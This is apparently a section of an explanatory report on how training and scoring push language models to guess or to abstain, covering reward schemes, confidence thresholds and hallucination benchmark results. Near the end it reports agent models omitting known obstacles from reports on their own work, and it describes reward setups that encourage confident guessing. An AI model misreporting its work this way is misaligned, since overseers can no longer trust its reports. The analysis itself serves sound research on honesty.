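Processing the whole dataset with GPT-5 mini cost $43.98, or about 1.3 cents per example. A million similar examples would cost about $12,700, plus the cost of running the base model ten times for each claim that requires knowledge. Two-thirds of the GPT-5 mini bill was for extracting claims and writing questions, and a developer could reuse those claims and questions for the next base model. These sums are small for a major developer, though Becker and colleagues consider the method too expensive for large datasets. Cost may be a smaller problem than writing good questions about answers that combine many facts with code or long reasoning.

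### What developers say they do

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a similar approach, based on the principle that training after pretraining should teach the model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Meta took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write questions about them, and sampled its answers without the passage. Llama 3 judged those answers against the passage. When its answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Meta used a refusal as the training answer. Meta's method tests recall of text the model has already seen, whereas Recall Rewrite tests the claims in example answers written by people.

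The company behind Qwen 3 has not released the training data for its finished chat model, so outsiders can't tell whether the company did something similar. That model declined to write 243 of the 500 biographies, about as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made 6,100 supported claims in the rest. A model can therefore refuse often without a large drop in supported claims, though the Qwen model also had much more training of other kinds.

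OLMo 3, an open model, gives a clearer view because its developers published a version from each stage of training. Becker and colleagues tested these versions on the same biographies and also applied Recall Rewrite to the base model.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Supported-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Then preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
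| Then reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |
| Recall Rewrite on the base model | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

Nearly all of the official model's refusals appeared after SFT, and it made slightly more supported claims at the end than before. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite had a supported-claim rate of 82.7%, compared with 78.5% for the finished official model. Becker and colleagues did not test whether later training would add to or undo the gains from matching the data.

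## Can rewards and scoring make a model admit ignorance?

Nearly all of OLMo 3's refusals appeared after SFT, in training stages that compare or score answers instead of supplying one to copy. Schulman argued in 2023 that models need this kind of training to learn when to abstain. According to The Decoder, he said that SFT can show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, but not when to do so, which he expected reinforcement learning to teach.

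### Learning from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so the training signal depends on what the model gets right. A model may learn to guess at first because some guesses succeed, but Goldberg argues that most invented answers are wrong and will lose points in the long run. Goldberg suggests a very high score for a right answer, a medium-low score for abstaining and a strongly negative score for a wrong answer.

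Suppose a model answers a question about an obscure chemist's birthplace eight times. It is right twice, wrong five times and says "I don't know" once. A common training method scores each attempt, then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The table shows how far each attempt's score is from the average under two scoring rules.

| Scores for right, "I don't know" and wrong | Average | Each right answer | "I don't know" | Each wrong answer |
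|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, 0, −1 | −0.375 | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |

The second rule encourages "I don't know", while the first discourages it exactly as much as naming the wrong city. If the question is instead about Einstein, and the model is right seven times and says "I don't know" once, the average score is 0.875 under both rules, so both discourage abstaining. The second rule therefore trains the model to abstain on the earlier question and answer the one about Einstein, without anyone having to list the facts it has learned. The model can extend this to new names only if something inside it distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

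If none of the eight attempts is "I don't know", the method has no abstention to encourage. Goldberg therefore suggests using supervised fine-tuning first, so that the model sometimes abstains, and then reinforcement learning to adjust when it abstains. Goldberg also worries that models would learn to abstain too often.

The scores are also hard to produce. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers was better but not how much better. To learn when to risk a guess, a model needs scores that reflect the size of the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one, and a ranking doesn't provide this. Long answers are even harder to score, since there may be one error in 100 lines of code, and the people comparing answers may not have the information to find it. Goldberg proposed letting the model write its own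 answer and having another model compare the answer's meaning with a reference written by a person.

### Why most tests reward a guess

Developers also use test scores to decide what to train for. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better choice whenever *p* is above zero.

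"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions written by experts). Nine of them marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing invented details. Language models also grade some of the other tests, and these graders sometimes accept wrong answers that sound right.

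Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't solve the problem. They contrast hallucination with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which a single test can address because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's score on other tests. A model that stops guessing, however, loses points on most of the major tests.

OpenAI's summary of their paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without searching.

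| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranked by right answers alone, the older o4-mini wins by two points, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

The mathematics shows the best way to take such a test, but it doesn't show that these tests are the main reason models guess. Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which changing the scoring changed how a developer trained its models. The incentive to guess is also weakest where a model knows least. A blind guess at a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing on a thousand such questions would add about three right answers. A blind guess on a four-option question gains a quarter of a point on average, which affects a ranking much more. GPT-5-thinking-mini also shows that a developer can release a model that abstains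 more even though its accuracy is slightly lower.

### Setting a price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. The instructions for each question would state a threshold *t*, along with these scores:

- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- −*t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer

If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

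$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. The table shows the expected score from answering at other thresholds.

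| Model's confidence | *t* = 0 (no penalty) | *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

India's engineering entrance exam penalises wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Researchers have also used penalties in hallucination tests, but usually without telling the model how large the penalty is, and so how confident it should be before answering. When this threshold is hidden, a cautious model does better under a heavy penalty and a bold one under a light penalty, so no single model is best at every penalty unless it is always right. Stating the threshold lets one model adapt to each, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether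 the model's errors fall as the threshold rises.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proposes adding these confidence thresholds to the tests developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, because developers can ignore separate hallucination tests.

A penalty can't make a model doubt an answer it is wrongly sure of. If it is 95% confident that Obama was born in Chicago, answering still looks worthwhile at a threshold of 90%. The scheme also treats all wrong answers alike, so a wrong drug dose loses as many points as a wrong album title. Its only outcomes are right, wrong and abstention. "Sometime in autumn" would be a truthful and partly useful answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but a grader expecting a date would have to fit it into one of those three. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the last two limits and argue that allowing for abstention is still better than having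 only right and wrong.

### Training with different rewards

The same idea works as a training reward. Kang and colleagues had already found that a model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions when the reward deducted 3 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. *TruthRL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests a similar scheme on open questions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

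The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models and tested them on four sets of factual questions, both with and without retrieved documents. Compared with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers, their method reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and raised a truthfulness score (right answers minus wrong answers) by 21.1%. If both figures are in percentage points, the model also gave about 8 points fewer right answers, because the score rose by that much less than wrong answers fell. The exchange would still be good at a threshold of 50%, but not for a user who wants an attempt at every question.

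Another approach keeps the answer and makes the model state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and use the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence. A model that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, and only 0.27 if it claims 90%.

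Honest reporting earns *p*² on average, so the model earns the most by also choosing the answer most likely to be right. A bad answer given with low confidence earns little. Damani and colleagues report that their method made the models much better calibrated without lowering accuracy, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse on those questions.

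Someone using such a model can choose a confidence threshold afterwards and ignore answers below it. A doctor might require 95% and a quiz player 30%. But false answers still appear unless software hides them, so this method reduces overconfidence more directly than it reduces false statements.

### When reinforcement learning discourages abstention

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks usually does the opposite of what Schulman proposed. The problems all have answers, so "This problem can't be solved" always scores zero, and training steadily discourages it.

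For *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) built a set of mathematics problems that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. An invented example is a question that asks how long a train takes to travel 120 miles without giving its speed. A model should point out that the speed is missing. Standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusal rate on such problems by more than 80%, and the models gave confident answers instead.

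When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, with refusal as the right response, models recovered much of their willingness to decline and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to factual questions. This suggests that the harm comes from what the training rewards, rather than from reinforcement learning or long reasoning as such.

Unanswerable problems differ from unknown facts, though. The train problem lacks the same information for every reader, so a developer can use one set of such problems for many models. Which facts are unknown depends on the model.

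OpenAI's o3 brought this question into public debate in April 2025. Its system card, the safety report published with the model, included PersonQA, which tests how accurately a model answers questions about public figures without using search. The last column assumes that a model declined every question it got neither right nor wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (older) | 47% | 16% | 37% |
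| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini (smaller) | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, which leads to more right ones and more wrong ones. This fits the numbers but leaves out how inaccurate the extra claims were. For every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26.

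The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since the models also differed in other ways, and OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the result. Yao and colleagues found that the order of training seems to matter. Models that went through SFT and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks generally hallucinated less, while models that went through only one of the two hallucinated more.

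Reasoning models from the same period did well when they were given the facts. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reports a 2025 leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that tested models on summarising short documents. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, added unsupported information to only 0.8% of its summaries, the lowest rate among the models listed. The rate for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, was between 1.2% and 1.5%. Whether reasoning models hallucinate more therefore depends on the task. In 2025 they could be among the best at staying close to a document and still often guess about facts they had to recall.

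### How current models score without search

The best models of late 2026 give far fewer wrong answers than those of a year earlier, but they differ widely in how they handle questions they can't answer. The AA-Omniscience benchmark shows this best because it tests models without search, lets them abstain and subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

When the test appeared in November 2025, even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Claude 4.1 Opus led because it had a low hallucination rate, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took first place by answering even more correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This means that in 88% of the cases where it didn't give the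 right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining.

The table compares it with two models on the harder version of the test used in autumn 2026. The wrong and declined columns come from the published scores, and the declined column includes partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025 version) | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
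| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and the share of wrong answers fell by about 36. The newer test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement in right answers is probably more than 6 points. But Carbon still didn't answer 41% of the questions correctly, so most of the fall in wrong answers must come from declining to answer. The scores show that a frontier model can decline most of the questions it can't answer correctly and still get more right than its predecessor, but they don't show which change in training made Carbon decline more often.

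Claude Fable 5.1 has the opposite profile, with the most knowledge and many more guesses. This is a reversal for Anthropic, whose lead in 2025 came from caution. Artificial Analysis (2026) had found in June that Claude Fable 5's record score came from accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. Claude Opus 4.8 contributed to that score, since Fable 5 passed it 9% of the questions.

Which of the two newer models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The next table shows the models' scores per 100 questions under Kalai and colleagues' penalties.

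| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Fable is ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. The last two rows are a little unfair to both models, because the test instructions rank declining above a wrong answer but don't include these penalties. A model that could adjust to a stated threshold would decline more often at 90% than at 50%, and Fable might then score much higher than −130.

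Other recent models fall between these two or beyond one of them. On the same test, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48, second to Carbon's 54. Opus's published accuracy implies that it got at most about 18% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly. It avoided errors partly by declining questions that Carbon would have got right.

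OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led an earlier edition of the leaderboard with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis. Astra wasn't among the top three for accuracy, so it answered at most about 21% of the questions wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate in that edition, 1%, and presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

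All these results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. They are unlikely to reflect memorised test questions, because across 86 models, scores on the public questions and on those Artificial Analysis keeps private differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Have the leaderboards changed?

Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream rankings to stop rewarding guesses. One of the best known, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, has moved some way towards this. The index combines several tests, and developers quote it when they release models. AA-Omniscience currently makes up 15% of the total score, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations.

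This combination also creates a hidden threshold that varies between models. For a model with Carbon's record, one more guess raises the index score only if the guess is more than about 58% likely to be right. For a model with Fable 5.1's record, correctly answering a question it would otherwise have declined barely changes the score. The right answer raises accuracy, but it also shrinks the group of questions used to calculate the hallucination rate, so the same number of wrong answers makes up a larger share of that group. Scoring models by right answers minus wrong answers would avoid this problem.

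Other parts of the index still reward guessing. HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, counts for 10% and gives credit only for right answers. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, outside the fixed question-and-answer format, in which a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This strongly discourages invention in work that would otherwise pass. But a document that would fail anyway gets no credit whether it contains an invented answer or an admission that the answer isn't in the files.

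### Developers' own figures and tests with search

Developers also publish hallucination figures, but these often measure something other than factual recall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same announcement says that Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities, which roughly matches the ratio between the two figures. The test therefore seems to cover claims about what the model can do, such as open a file or send an email. A model could improve on it without getting better at declining factual questions it can't answer.

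Google's figures mostly concern agents. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports the company's lowest fabrication rate so far in internal tests of its coding tool, Antigravity, but doesn't give the rate. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* adds that Neon passed 99.2% of an internal test of agent honesty. Outsiders can't compare either result with another company's models.

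An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. If an agent's report doesn't mention that a file was missing, every sentence in it may still be true. Tests that count false claims would miss such omissions, and a reward for completed tasks could encourage them, just as right-or-wrong scoring encourages guesses.

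With search, current models can find most of the facts that tests ask for. On BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find on the web, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got 91.5% right, Claude Opus 5 got 90.8% and Claude Fable 5 got 87.4%. These scores are much higher than any on AA-Omniscience, but the two tests ask different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much search helps. The scores also don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Astra would be very reliable if it declined to answer the remaining 8.5% of questions, but if it invented answers to them, users would have no warning of which answers were false.

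Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds no convincing answer, a model scored only on right answers still gains by guessing. Gemini's research agent, for example, identified none of the unanswerable questions in Zhan and colleagues' test as unanswerable. That agent is older than the Gemini 4 models. Repeating the test with Carbon, and counting right, wrong and declined answers separately, would show whether Carbon is still cautious when it can search, as it is when answering from memory.
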